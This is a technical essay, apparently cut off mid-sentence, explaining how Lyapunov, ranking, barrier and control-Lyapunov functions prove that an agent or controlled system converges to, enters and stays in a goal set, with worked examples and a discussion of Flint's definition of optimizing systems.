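# Lyapunov functions as proof that an agent is progressing toward a goal set

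## What a Lyapunov function is and why it proves arrival

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that is smallest at a goal and falls whenever the system moves. If such a function exists and a few side conditions hold, the system must approach the goal from every starting state the proof covers. The proof doesn't require computing the system's paths. Engineers use these functions to prove that robots, vehicles and power systems settle where they should. The same argument applies to any agent whose behaviour can be written as a rule leading from one state to the next.

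The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea in 1892 in *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*, which he defended as his doctoral dissertation at Moscow University that year, according to a University of St Andrews biography. The book's "second method" is now called the Lyapunov function method. Halanay and Răsvan, writing for the book's centenary, remark that it has since drawn more attention than the first method.

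The idea grew out of physical energy. Chen, in *Stability*, considers a mass on a spring with friction, with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$. Its total energy is $\tfrac12 kx_1^2 + \tfrac12 mx_2^2$, which changes at the rate $-bx_2^2$, where $b$ is the strength of the friction. Friction only removes energy, so the mass must end at rest. According to Lund University's *Lyapunov Stability*, Lyapunov's contribution was to formalise this link between dissipated energy and stability. Any function with the right properties can take the place of physical energy.

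### States, policies and goals

Suppose a robot has to drive to a charging dock. Its state is the list of numbers that affect what happens next, such as position, heading and speed. The state space is the set of all states that the model of the robot and its surroundings can be in. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes. In discrete time, the state changes in steps, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t$ is the action at step $t$. In continuous time, the rule gives the state's rate of change, $\dot x = f(x, u)$.

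A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Fixing the policy and feeding its actions back into the dynamics produces the closed loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write it as $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) = g(x_t)$, where $g$ maps each state to the next. A Lyapunov function in the basic sense is a statement about $g$, and therefore about one particular policy in one particular model. A later section uses the function to choose the actions.

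The goal set $G$ is the region of the state space that the agent is meant to reach. For the robot, $G$ might contain every state in which it stands still within two centimetres of the dock. Textbooks usually take $G$ to be a single resting point at the origin. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, point out that the definitions of stability also apply to a set once distance to the set replaces distance to the point.

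### The conditions and the proof

In discrete time, a continuous function $V$ on the state space proves convergence to $G$ for a continuous closed loop $g$ if three things hold:

1. $V(x) = 0$ for every state in $G$, and $V(x) > 0$ for every other state.
2. $V(g(x)) < V(x)$ for every state outside $G$, and $V(g(x)) = 0$ for every state inside it.
3. For every number $c$, the set of states with $V(x) \le c$ is bounded.

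The second item is the decrease condition. The set in the third item is a sublevel set of $V$, and much of the proof relies on sublevel sets. A proposed function is called a candidate until someone proves that it meets the conditions, after which it is called a certificate.

If the agent starts at $x_0$ with $V(x_0) = c$, then after one step $V$ is still at most $c$, so the new state lies in the same sublevel set, $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$. The same argument applies to every later step. Every sublevel set of $V$ is therefore forward-invariant, meaning that the closed loop never leaves it once inside. This keeps the agent's path in a bounded region.

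The decrease in $V$ then makes the path converge to $G$. For any $\varepsilon$ between $0$ and $c$, the shell of states where $V$ lies between $\varepsilon$ and $c$ is closed and bounded and contains no goal states. From each state in the shell, the next step lowers $V$ by a positive amount. Since that amount varies continuously over a closed and bounded set, it has a smallest value $\gamma > 0$, and every step from the shell lowers $V$ by at least $\gamma$. But $V$ began at $c$ and cannot go below zero, so the path can take at most $c/\gamma$ steps in the shell before $V$ drops below $\varepsilon$, and $V$ never rises again. This holds for every such $\varepsilon$, so $V$ tends to zero. Inside a bounded region, $V$ can be close to zero only near $G$, so the distance to $G$ also tends to zero.

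Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, use the same argument to prove the theorem by contradiction for a goal at the origin. The theorem guarantees only that the agent gets arbitrarily close to the goal. Guaranteeing that it enters the goal set after a finite number of steps requires a stronger condition, which the next section covers.

A function can decrease at every step without approaching zero. Suppose a policy switches abruptly, so that a state $x$ on the number line moves to $(x+1)/2$ when $x$ is above 1 and to $x/2$ otherwise. The function $V(x) = |x|$ drops at every state except zero, yet a path from 2 goes through 1.5, 1.25, and 1.125 and never gets below 1. The jump in the policy at 1 breaks the continuity that produced $\gamma$. One remedy, used by Li and colleagues, is to require $V(g(x)) - V(x) \le -\kappa V(x)$ for some fixed $\kappa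 > 0$, so that each step removes at least the fraction $\kappa$ of the current value. After $t$ steps, $V$ is at most $(1-\kappa)^t$ times its starting value, so it falls to zero whether or not the policy is continuous.

The third condition matters, though it too looks like a technicality. A 2011 lecture from KTH, Stockholm's technical university, shows what can go wrong without it, using $V(x) = x_1^2/(1+x_1^2) + x_2^2$. The first term stays below 1 however large $x_1$ becomes, so a state can go to infinity along $x_1$ while a shrinking $x_2$ keeps $V$ falling.

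In continuous time, the decrease condition is $\dot V(x) < 0$ outside the goal. By the chain rule, $V$ changes along a path at the rate $\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x))$, where $\nabla V$ is the vector of slopes of $V$. Stanford University's *Basic Lyapunov theory* (2009) gives the matching proof. In the shell, the rate is at most some $-a < 0$, so after time $T$ there, $V$ is at most $V(x_0) - aT$. The path cannot stay in the shell for longer than $V(x_0)/a$, because $V$ would then be negative.

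Notice that $\dot V(x)$ depends only on the current state. Checking the condition means checking an inequality at each point, with no differential equation to solve. Stanford University gives an example in which nobody could solve it, because the equations are incomplete:

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1 + g(x_2), \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_2 + h(x_1).$$

Suppose $g$ and $h$ are unknown couplings, each of which returns at most half the size of its input. Let $V = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. Then $\dot V = -x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_1 g(x_2) + x_2 h(x_1)$, and the last two terms together are at most $|x_1x_2|$, which is at most $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$. So $\dot V \le -V$, and every path converges to the origin exponentially fast for any couplings that satisfy the bound.

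### Why distance to the goal is often the wrong measure

In that example $V$ was half the squared distance to the goal. Distance is the natural first candidate, and it fails for many systems that do reach their goals, because getting there can require moving away first. A car that has to reverse out of a parking space is an everyday case. The effect already appears in the simplest systems with two coordinates. Consider $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ with

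$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each coordinate halves at every step, but the first also gains twice the second's old value. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the state goes to $(2, 0.5)$, and its distance from the origin more than doubles.

For a linear system like this one there is a recipe for a better function. Try a quadratic form $V(x) = x^\top P x$, with $P$ a symmetric matrix. One step changes it by $x^\top(A^\top P A - P)x$. To make every step lower $V$ by exactly the squared distance $\|x\|^2$, choose $P$ to satisfy

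$$A^\top P A - P = -I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the discrete-time Lyapunov equation, and since $P$ enters it linearly, solving it is routine algebra. Here it comes to three equations in the three distinct entries of $P$:

- $0.25\,p_{11} - p_{11} = -1$, which gives $p_{11} = 4/3$;
- $p_{11} + 0.25\,p_{12} - p_{12} = 0$, which gives $p_{12} = 16/9$;
- $4p_{11} + 2p_{12} + 0.25\,p_{22} - p_{22} = -1$, which gives $p_{22} = 356/27$.

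The entry $p_{11}$ and the determinant of $P$ (about 14.4) are both positive, which for a two-by-two symmetric matrix guarantees that $V$ is positive everywhere except at the origin. The path then looks like this:

| Step | State | Distance to the origin | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 13.19 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 12.19 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 2.02 | 7.94 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | 1.51 | 3.87 |
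| 4 | (1, 0.0625) | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| 5 | (0.625, 0.03125) | 0.63 | 0.60 |

After four steps, $V$ has fallen by 88%, even though the state is very slightly farther from the origin than it was at the start. Someone monitoring only distance would conclude that the system had made no progress.

Bof and colleagues give the solution of the Lyapunov equation as an infinite sum, which with $I$ on the right-hand side is $P = \sum_{t \ge 0} (A^\top)^t A^t$. Substituting this into $V(x) = x^\top P x$ shows that $V(x)$ is the sum of the squared distances at the present step and all future steps. Starting from $(0,1)$, the sum is $1 + 4.25 + 4.06 + 2.27 + \dots = 13.19$. Each step deletes the first term, so $V$ has to fall even when the next term is larger than the one just deleted. The sum already includes the later distances that the second coordinate causes, which is why $P$ weights its square about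 ten times as heavily as that of the first. The largest eigenvalue of $P$ is about 13.45, so $V(x)$ is at most $13.45\,\|x\|^2$. Since each step removes $\|x\|^2$ from $V$, it removes at least 7.4% of $V$ from any state.

$V$ is still a squared distance, but measured in stretched coordinates. Stanford University's *Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory* shows that in any stable linear system, ordinary distance shrinks at every step once the coordinates change from $x$ to $P^{1/2}x$, so when distance fails to shrink in the original coordinates, the cause is the choice of axes.

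For continuous-time linear systems $\dot x = Ax$, the equation becomes $A^\top P + PA = -I$. Mitra (2026), in *Stability Verification*, applies it to a toy economy in which national income and consumer spending affect each other. If income starts one unit above equilibrium and spending starts at equilibrium, income rises further at first, but $V$ falls from the start. Mitra also gives a non-geometric example, a program with two counters $x$ and $y$. While $x$ is positive, each pass lowers $x$ by one and raises $y$ by two; after that, each pass lowers $y$ by one. Starting from $(2, 0)$, $y$ rises to 4 before it falls, but the function $3x + y$ falls by one on every pass, from 6 to 0.

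### How far the guarantee reaches

So far the conditions have applied to the whole state space. In practice they usually hold only near the goal, and sometimes no function could satisfy them everywhere. A pendulum with friction can come to rest hanging straight down after one full turn or after none. If those are different angles in the model, no function can prove that every path ends at angle zero.

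The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the goal. A local Lyapunov function identifies part of this region. Caltech's *Nonlinear Systems* (2011) states that, in continuous time, if a sublevel set is bounded and the decrease condition holds everywhere in it except at the goal, then the set is forward-invariant and lies inside the region of attraction. The natural way to find such a set is to raise the level $c$ until the sublevel set touches a state where the decrease condition fails, then use a level just below that.

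A path that starts near the edge of the checked region can leave it while $V$ is still falling, and nobody has checked what happens outside. So a state where $V$ decreases is not necessarily a safe start. Dawson and colleagues state their theorem with the whole state set as the region of attraction, which is too strong a claim unless paths cannot leave that set and the sublevel sets are bounded.

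Discrete time adds a further problem, since the state can jump past the boundary in one step. Let $V = x_1^2/100 + x_2^2$, and suppose someone has checked the decrease condition on the square where both coordinates lie between $-1$ and $1$. A step from $(0, 0.5)$ to $(3, 0)$ lowers $V$ from 0.25 to 0.09, so it passes the check, but it lands outside the square. Li and colleagues prevent this by also requiring that, from every state in the part of the sublevel set they certify, the next state lie in the checked box. The proof by Bof and colleagues doesn't address the issue. Close enough to the goal, the continuity of $g$ keeps the next state in the box, but a certificate meant to cover a large region needs to state the requirement explicitly.

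The certified set can also be far smaller than the true region of attraction. In a worked example from North Dakota State University, the largest region that the chosen function certifies is the ellipse $x^2/2 + y^2/4 = 1/9$, which extends less than half a unit from the goal along the x-axis and two thirds of a unit along the y-axis. Simulation shows that the true region is much larger, but this function gives no information about states outside the ellipse.

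### What a failed search means

The method as a whole is one-sided in the same way. A valid Lyapunov function proves convergence, but failing to find one does not disprove it. LaValle (2020), in *Lyapunov Functions*, notes that other means may still establish stability when the method fails.

The pendulum with friction shows that a proof of convergence can depend on the choice of function. Its energy falls at a rate proportional to the square of its speed, which is zero at the top of each swing, where the pendulum stops for an instant. The strict decrease condition therefore fails, and energy alone proves only that small swings stay small. Schuster (2024), in *Nonlinear Systems and Control*, replaces the speed term in the energy with a quadratic form that mixes angle and speed, and the new function proves convergence. LaSalle's invariance principle can also prove convergence using the original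 energy function, because it allows moments of zero decrease as long as no path can remain in such states except at the goal.

Bof and colleagues prove that a linear system $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ converges to the origin from every start exactly when the Lyapunov equation has a positive definite solution $P$, meaning that $x^\top P x$ is positive for every nonzero $x$. If no such solution exists, the system does not converge from every start. For nonlinear systems, theorems guarantee that a Lyapunov function exists under certain assumptions, but they rarely provide one in usable form.

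Showing that an agent will *not* arrive takes separate evidence. One path that provably stays away from the goal is enough. A function can also show this, by a theorem in the Stanford University lecture. If $V$ never rises along any path, and its value at some state $w$ is lower than at the goal point, then a path from $w$ cannot converge to the goal, because $V$ would have to rise on the way.

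## Describing the goal as a set of states and choosing what to prove

Before looking for a Lyapunov function to prove that an agent reaches its goal, someone has to describe the goal as a set of states. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives a general account of processes that have a goal. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move to a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. Flint treats the agent and its surroundings as one system, as in a closed-loop model. Flint's target set corresponds to the goal set, and the basin to the region of attraction.

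A team of builders shut in with materials and a blueprint fits the definition, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. Colliding billiard balls don't fit, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't fit either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

Flint's first example is a short program that finds $\sqrt2$ by gradient descent, repeatedly stepping downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the estimate $x$ while the program runs, the program still converges to the same answer. Flint says the basin is every number the computer can represent.

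Checking that claim with a Lyapunov function shows that it is too broad. With the essay's step size of 0.001, one step takes $x$ to $x(1.008 - 0.004x^2)$. Let $e = x^2 - 2$ and $V = e^2$. Each step multiplies $e$ by $0.984 - 0.007968e + 0.000016e^2$, which lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$ exactly when $-2 < e < 500$. So $V$ falls when $x$ is nonzero and less than about 22.4 in absolute value, except at the two roots, where $V$ is already zero. Starting from 100, the program jumps to about $-3{,}899$, then to more than 200 million. If it starts at 0, it stays there, and from $-1$ it converges to $-\sqrt2$. The positive estimates with $V < 4$ are those between 0 and 2, and $V$ certifies convergence to $\sqrt2$ from all of them.

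Flint's definition describes where whole paths end up, so testing it directly means running the system from many starting states. With a Lyapunov function $V$, we instead test an inequality about a single step.

A single push that leaves the system inside its basin cannot change where it ends up, and the Lyapunov proof starts again from the new state. A review posted beneath the essay argues from this that the clause about disturbances is redundant, and that without it only the textbook idea of an attractor remains. But repeated pushes can stop the system from ever settling, even if none takes it out of the basin, when each one raises $V$ by as much as the system lowers it in between. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by requiring $V$ to fall under every disturbance up to a stated size.

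Disturbances can also affect the agent itself. Flint's example is a self-driving car that recovers when someone moves it along the road but not when someone alters the memory holding its code. A certificate covers only the variables in its state space, so a proof about the car's position and speed doesn't cover changes to its code.

### How small the target has to be

Without the word "small", Flint's definition would cover almost any system. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, describes the problem of trivial targets: whatever path a system takes, one could claim it was aiming for exactly the outcome it produced. The group says the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

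Flint excludes a capped bottle of water because its target set is as large as its basin. The molecules stay inside, but the system doesn't move toward a smaller set of states. The universe as a whole is at best a very weak case of movement toward a target, because nearly all its possible configurations already have close to maximum entropy. However, size depends on the model, because adding variables that reset to zero after one step can make the basin arbitrarily large without enlarging the target.

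A Lyapunov function doesn't show that the goal set $G$ was well chosen. If $G$ is the entire state space, $V = 0$ satisfies every condition in the definition. Choosing $G$ based on the task before searching for $V$ guards against this. If $G$ is instead chosen to fit the states where an agent was seen to stop, the resulting theorem may still be correct about the agent's motion, but it is no evidence that the agent does its job.

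The review also objects to a yes-or-no target and prefers utilities that grade every state. Flint's own example of a person trying to make money shows why, since a bank balance has no upper limit and so no final state. To certify anything here, someone would have to pick a threshold, such as a balance of at least £10,000. $V$ measures how much remains to be done before the goal is reached, rather than the utility of the current state. For example, a state halfway through surgery can have a lower $V$ than the state before the first incision and still be a worse place to stop.

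The review's main objection is that the definition leaves out learning, since an agent can steer toward an outcome in a class of environments without knowing in advance which one it is in. A basic Lyapunov certificate, by contrast, covers one closed loop in one model.

### Falling without arriving

A system that "tends to move to" a target may never reach it. In the previous section, a policy with a jump kept $V$ falling forever without reaching the goal. A policy with no jump can do the same. Suppose an agent's state $x$ starts at 2 and each step changes it to $(x+1)/2$, with $V = x$ and the goal $x \le 0.5$. After $t$ steps, $V$ is $1 + 2^{-t}$, so it falls at every step but stays above 1.

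The decrease condition fails at $x = 1$, a resting point outside the goal. The path approaches that point without reaching it, so someone monitoring $V$ along the path would never see the condition fail.

If the goal is instead $x \le 1$, the agent gets arbitrarily close but never enters it. On the interval from 0 to 2, the function $V = \max(x-1, 0)$ is a valid certificate of convergence to this goal, so a correct proof of convergence doesn't guarantee entry. If the goal is $x \le 1.1$, the agent enters at step 4.

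*A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) distinguishes stability from reachability by arrival time, which may be infinite for stability but must be finite for reachability. If an agent converges to a point in the interior of the goal set, it also enters the set in finite time. For example, a robot that converges to the centre of its dock must eventually come within two centimetres of it, although the convergence theorem alone doesn't give the time.

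### Bounding the number of steps

Computer scientists have long needed proofs of finite arrival, because a program that only approaches its end never returns an answer. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes their standard tool, the ranking function, as the counterpart for program termination of the Lyapunov function for stability. For a system with real-valued states, a ranking function satisfies $V(x) \ge 0$ everywhere and

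$$V(g(x)) \le V(x) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ outside } G,$$

with one fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. By the same counting argument as in the convergence proof, the agent enters $G$ within $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ steps, since $V$ would otherwise become negative. Because the condition itself supplies the fixed drop, the argument uses no continuity and no bounded sublevel sets.

Programs often meet the fixed-drop requirement automatically. If $V$ takes only whole-number values, as in the two-counter program in the previous section, every drop is at least one. With real numbers, the drops can shrink. In the example that started from 2, they are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so there is no $\varepsilon > 0$ for which every drop is at least $\varepsilon$.

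To prove that an agent enters the goal set within $N$ steps from every state in a set of starting states, it is enough to show that $V(x_0) \le N\varepsilon$ at each one. Any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays, so Flint also suggests a deadline, asking only whether a system tends toward its target "up to time T".

The percentage drop from the previous section gives a different bound. Its limit on $V$ after $t$ steps, $(1-\kappa)^t V(x_0)$, never reaches zero when $\kappa < 1$, so the goal has to include every state with $V$ at or below some positive level $v$. The agent is certain to have entered once

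$$t \ge \frac{\ln(V(x_0)/v)}{-\ln(1-\kappa)}.$$

If the bound on $V$ shrinks by 10% per step, going from 100 to 1 takes $4.605/0.1054 = 43.7$, which rounds up to 44 steps. The bound is 1.08 after 43 steps and 0.97 after 44. Starting from 200 adds only seven steps, whereas with a fixed drop per step it would double the bound on the number of steps.

The bound depends heavily on how we measure the drop. Outside the goal in this example, $V$ is above 1, so a 10% drop is always at least 0.1. Using 0.1 as $\varepsilon$ gives a bound of 1,000 steps, which is true but nearly useless. Taking the logarithm of $V$ first turns the 10% drop into a fixed drop of about 0.105, which gives the earlier bound of 44 steps.

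If a policy always reaches the goal set in finitely many steps, the number of steps remaining is a ranking function, since it falls by one at each step. Computing that number usually requires running the system. In practice, people look for a simpler nonnegative function $V$ that falls by at least $\varepsilon$ at each step, which makes $V/\varepsilon$ an upper bound on the number of steps remaining.

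### Avoiding unsafe states on the way

A ranking function doesn't restrict the route an agent takes to the goal. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor 20 metres long has state $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the distance to the end and $y$ is its offset from the centre line. Each step moves it forward one metre and halves $y$. The goal is the last metre, $0 \le x \le 1$, so $V = x$ with $\varepsilon = 1$ proves entry within 20 steps. But the robot hits a wall if $|y|$ reaches 1, and $V$ doesn't depend on $y$, so this proof doesn't rule out a collision.

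A barrier function $B$ proves that the system never reaches an unsafe state from any starting state. $B$ is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and the system can't move from a state where $B \le 0$ to one where $B > 0$. In continuous time, Edwards and colleagues ensure this by requiring $\dot B < 0$ wherever $B = 0$. To reach an unsafe state, the system would have to cross $B = 0$ from below, which it can't do because $B$ is decreasing there.

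In discrete time the path could jump over the zero level, so the condition must require $B(g(x)) \le 0$ at every state with $B(x) \le 0$. If the robot starts with $|y| \le 0.8$, then $B = |y| - 0.9$ works, because it is negative at every start and positive at the walls, and halving $y$ never raises it. Together, $V$ and $B$ prove the reach-avoid claim that the robot enters the goal within 20 steps without first touching a wall. The conditions on $V$ and $B$ need to hold only at states outside the goal with $B \le 0$, since the robot visits no others before it arrives.

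One function can do both jobs. The reach-while-avoid certificate that Edwards and colleagues use for continuous time has three conditions:

- $V \le 0$ at every start;
- $V > 0$ on the boundary of the safe region;
- $\dot V \le -\gamma$, for a fixed $\gamma > 0$, at every safe state outside the goal where $V \le 0$.

$V$ starts at or below zero and falls along the path, so the path can't reach the boundary. The safe region is closed and bounded, so $V$ has a lowest value $m$ on it, and the path must enter the goal within $(V(x_0) - m)/\gamma$ units of time. With $V(x_0) = -1$, $m = -5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, this limit is eight seconds.

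### Staying after arrival

The corridor robot enters the goal and, unless its policy tells it to brake, drives out of the far end on the next step. Both $V$ and $B$ remain valid, because neither has to satisfy any condition inside the goal. The reach-avoid guarantee therefore covers the robot only until it reaches the goal. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) warn in *Fossil 2.0*, which describes software that searches for certificates, that a path can leave the goal after entering it and may then enter the unsafe set.

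The simplest remedy is to prove that $G$ is forward-invariant, so that $g(x)$ lies in $G$ for every $x$ in $G$. This holds if the robot stops whenever $x \le 1$. Forward invariance can be too strict, for example when a vehicle overshoots slightly before settling, so the framework paper allows a larger final set around the goal. The robot might have to come within two centimetres of the dock and then never drift more than five centimetres away. A second barrier function proves that the robot, starting from anywhere in the goal, never crosses the edge of the final set.

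A single function $V$ can also prove that the agent enters the final set and eventually stays there. $V$ must keep falling inside the final set until it drops below some level that is lower than its value anywhere on that set's edge, after which the path can't leave. The drawback is that nobody can specify the size and shape of the inner region beforehand, because it is a sublevel set of whichever $V$ the search finds.

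Meng and colleagues show that, in principle, combining approach and avoidance in one function loses no generality. They assume that the goal set is closed and bounded, the unsafe set is closed, and the two don't overlap. A suitable smooth function then exists if and only if the system is stable at the goal and converges to it from all the given starts without ever entering the unsafe set. Its domain contains the goal and the starts and excludes the unsafe set, and its value grows without limit toward the domain's edge. The theorem gives no method for finding the function.

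The result for entering and staying is slightly weaker, because reaching a set doesn't imply stability. A path can start beside the target and travel a long way before reaching it. The function guaranteed by this result may tolerate only disturbances slightly smaller than those the system tolerates.

### Functions that only fail to rise

Many natural measures of progress don't change at every step. Suppose a robot has to deliver boxes one at a time, and each delivery takes at most ten steps. The number of undelivered boxes $n$ never rises, but it stays constant during each trip, so it fails the strict decrease condition.

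LaSalle's invariance principle covers cases where $V$ never rises but may stay flat at some states. Suppose the closed loop is continuous and has a closed, bounded, forward-invariant region where a continuous $V$ never rises along any path. Let $E$ be the set of states in that region where $V$ is momentarily flat, and let $M$ be the largest subset of $E$ that the system maps onto itself. Every path that starts in the region converges to $M$.

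The proof is short. Since $V$ never rises and has a minimum on the region, its value along the path converges to some number. By continuity, $V$ has that same value at every state the path keeps returning close to. The system maps the set of those states onto itself, so $V$ stays constant along any path that starts in the set, and the set lies inside $M$.

For the delivery robot, $E$ includes every state partway through a trip. But every trip ends in a delivery, so the robot can't stay in those states, and $M$ contains only the state in which it has finished. For a satellite in an undisturbed orbit, energy never changes, so $E$ and $M$ both contain every state in the region and the principle gives no information. This agrees with Flint's conclusion that the satellite is not an optimizing system.

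*A survey on Lyapunov functions for epidemic compartmental models* uses LaSalle's principle to complete a proof. When each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, the function $V = \tfrac12 I^2$, where $I$ is the infected population, shows that infection dies out but not where the rest of the population settles. LaSalle's principle leaves only the infection-free states to examine, and the model has a single equilibrium there, so the whole population converges to it.

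The principle also holds in discrete time, although *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2017) remarks that most textbooks treat only continuous time. Neither version bounds the time needed to reach the goal. For the delivery robot, we can get a bound from a function that equals $10(n-1) + d$ while boxes remain and zero afterwards, where $d$ is the number of steps until the next delivery. This function falls by at least one at every step, including the step on which $d$ resets for a new trip. With five boxes, its initial value is at most 50, so the robot finishes within 50 steps.

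### Which condition each claim needs

The table gives the discrete-time conditions for a closed loop without randomness. The corresponding conditions for random systems require $V$ to fall only on average.

| Claim | What to prove | Bound on steps to entry |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches $G$ in the limit | $V$ is zero on $G$ and positive elsewhere; $V$ falls at every state outside $G$ and stays zero inside; $V$ and $g$ are continuous; sublevel sets are bounded | None |
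| Approaches $G$, with flat stretches | $V$ never rises on a closed, bounded, forward-invariant region; $V$ and $g$ are continuous; $M$ lies inside $G$ | None |
| Enters $G$ in finite time | $V \ge 0$; $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ at every state outside $G$ | $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ |
| Enters $G$ within $N$ steps | The finite-time condition, and $V(x_0) \le N\varepsilon$ at every start | $N$ |
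| Enters $G$ and stays | The finite-time condition, and $g(x)$ is in $G$ for every $x$ in $G$ | $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ |
| Enters $G$ without first entering an unsafe state | $B \le 0$ at every start and $B > 0$ at every unsafe state; at every state outside $G$ with $B \le 0$, the next state also has $B \le 0$ and $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$; $V \ge 0$ wherever $B \le 0$ | $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$ |

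## Using the function to choose actions

The first two sections took the policy as given and used $V$ to judge it. A similar function can also help to choose the actions. A control-Lyapunov function is a function that some available action can decrease in every state outside the goal. The other conditions on $V$ carry over from the first section. With the goal at the origin, every other state $x$ must have an action $u$ with

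$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u) < 0.$$

In discrete time the inequality is $V(f(x,u)) < V(x)$. Sontag remarks in *Stability and Stabilization* that the same idea appears in the position scores of game-playing programs and in the neural-network "critics" of learning control.

A control-Lyapunov function $V$ proves that every state outside the goal has an action that lowers $V$, but a guarantee about a particular agent needs a further proof that its policy takes such an action. For example, let $\dot x = x^3 + u$ and $V = x^2/2$, so that $\dot V = x^4 + xu$. Any action that points toward zero and is larger in magnitude than $|x|^3$ lowers $V$, so $V$ is a control-Lyapunov function on the whole line. But under the policy $u = -x$, $\dot V = x^4 - x^2$, which is negative only when $0 < |x| < 1$. From $x = 2$, the state moves away from zero, initially at speed 6, and never comes back. *Control Barrier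 Functions* (2019) gives the theorem that a policy drives the system to the goal if it always picks an action that lowers $V$ at a required rate and is Lipschitz, meaning that the action varies with the state at a bounded rate.

Most of the theory concerns systems that are affine in the action, $\dot x = f_0(x) + f_1(x)u$. For these, $\dot V = a(x) + b(x)u$, with $a = \nabla V\cdot f_0$ and $b = \nabla V\cdot f_1$. If $b(x)$ is nonzero, a large enough action of the right sign makes $V$ fall. Otherwise, the action has no effect on $\dot V$, which equals $a(x)$. The decrease condition is therefore equivalent to $a(x) < 0$ at every non-goal state where $b(x) = 0$.

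Sontag's example is a frictionless spring with a motor, $\dot x_1 = x_2$, $\dot x_2 = -x_1 + u$. The energy $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ fails the test because its rate of change is $x_2u$, which is zero whenever the mass is momentarily at rest. The function $\tfrac32x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ passes. The motor can't affect its rate of change on the line $x_1 = -2x_2$, but the function still decreases there at the rate $5x_2^2$.

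### Artstein's theorem

Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that an affine system has a differentiable control-Lyapunov function if and only if it has a stabilising policy that is Lipschitz near every state except possibly the goal. If such a policy exists, its closed loop has a Lyapunov function. The policy's action lowers that function in every state, so the function is also a control-Lyapunov function.

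The other direction relies on averaging. Since $a + bu < 0$ is linear in $u$, any average of two actions that lower $V$ also lowers $V$. An action that lowers $V$ in one state also lowers it in nearby states, so we can cover the state space with small patches, choose an action for each patch that lowers $V$ throughout it, and blend the actions smoothly where patches overlap.

Without the affine form, blending can fail. Sontag gives the system

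$$\dot x = x\,p\,q, \qquad p = (u-1)^2 + 1 - x, \qquad q = (u+1)^2 + x - 2.$$

At $x = 1.5$, both $u = -1$ and $u = 1$ move the state toward zero, but their average, $u = 0$, moves it away. Below $x = 1$, only actions near $-1$ move it toward zero, and above $x = 2$, only actions near $1$ do. Every state has an action that works, but any policy that always picks one must be discontinuous somewhere between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$.

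Under Artstein's theorem, the policy may be discontinuous at the goal. For example, take $\dot x = x + x^2u$ and $V = x^2/2$. At $x = 0.01$, only actions below $-100$ lower $V$. The policy $u = -2/x$ drives $x$ to zero from every starting state, but its actions grow without limit as $x$ approaches zero. The small control property excludes such cases by requiring that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, in every non-goal state within $\delta$ of the goal, some action of magnitude less than $\varepsilon$ lowers $V$. An affine system has a stabilising policy that is continuous everywhere, including at the goal, exactly when it has a control-Lyapunov function with this property.

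### Sontag's formula

Artstein's proof doesn't produce a usable policy. Sontag supplied one in 1989, as *From Sontag's to Cardano-Lyapunov Formula for Systems Not Affine in the Control* (2024) recounts. To derive it for a single action, choose a rate at which $V$ should fall and solve for $u$. Sontag's rate is $\sqrt{a^2+b^4}$, which is zero only if $a$ and $b$ both are, and that happens only at the goal. Setting $a + bu = -\sqrt{a^2+b^4}$ gives

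$$u = -\frac{a+\sqrt{a^2+b^4}}{b},$$

with $u = 0$ where $b = 0$.

Away from the goal, $a$ is negative wherever $b$ approaches zero. The numerator is then close to $b^4/(2|a|)$, so $u$ shrinks like $b^3$ even after division by $b$.

The $b^4$ under the square root ensures that $u$ tends to zero near the goal. The square root is at most $|a| + b^2$. If $a \le 0$, then $|u| \le |b|$. If $a > 0$, the small control property gives $a < \varepsilon|b|$, so $|u| \le 2\varepsilon + |b|$. Since $V$ has its minimum at the goal, $b$ tends to zero there, and so does $u$. With $b^2$ under the root instead, the same bound would contain an extra 1 and would not show that $u$ tends to zero.

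For $\dot x = x^3 + u$, we have $a = x^4$ and $b = x$, so the formula gives $u = -x^3 - x\sqrt{x^4+1}$, and the closed loop is $\dot x = -x\sqrt{x^4+1}$. At $x = 1$, the control is $u = -(1+\sqrt2) \approx -2.414$.

### The smallest action that makes enough progress

Krstić and Bhan (2026), in *Families of Control-Cost-Parametrized Inverse-Optimal Universal Stabilizers*, object that Sontag's formula gives an engineer nothing to tune. An alternative is to choose a required rate of decrease $W(x)$, positive outside the goal, and then take the smallest action that achieves it:

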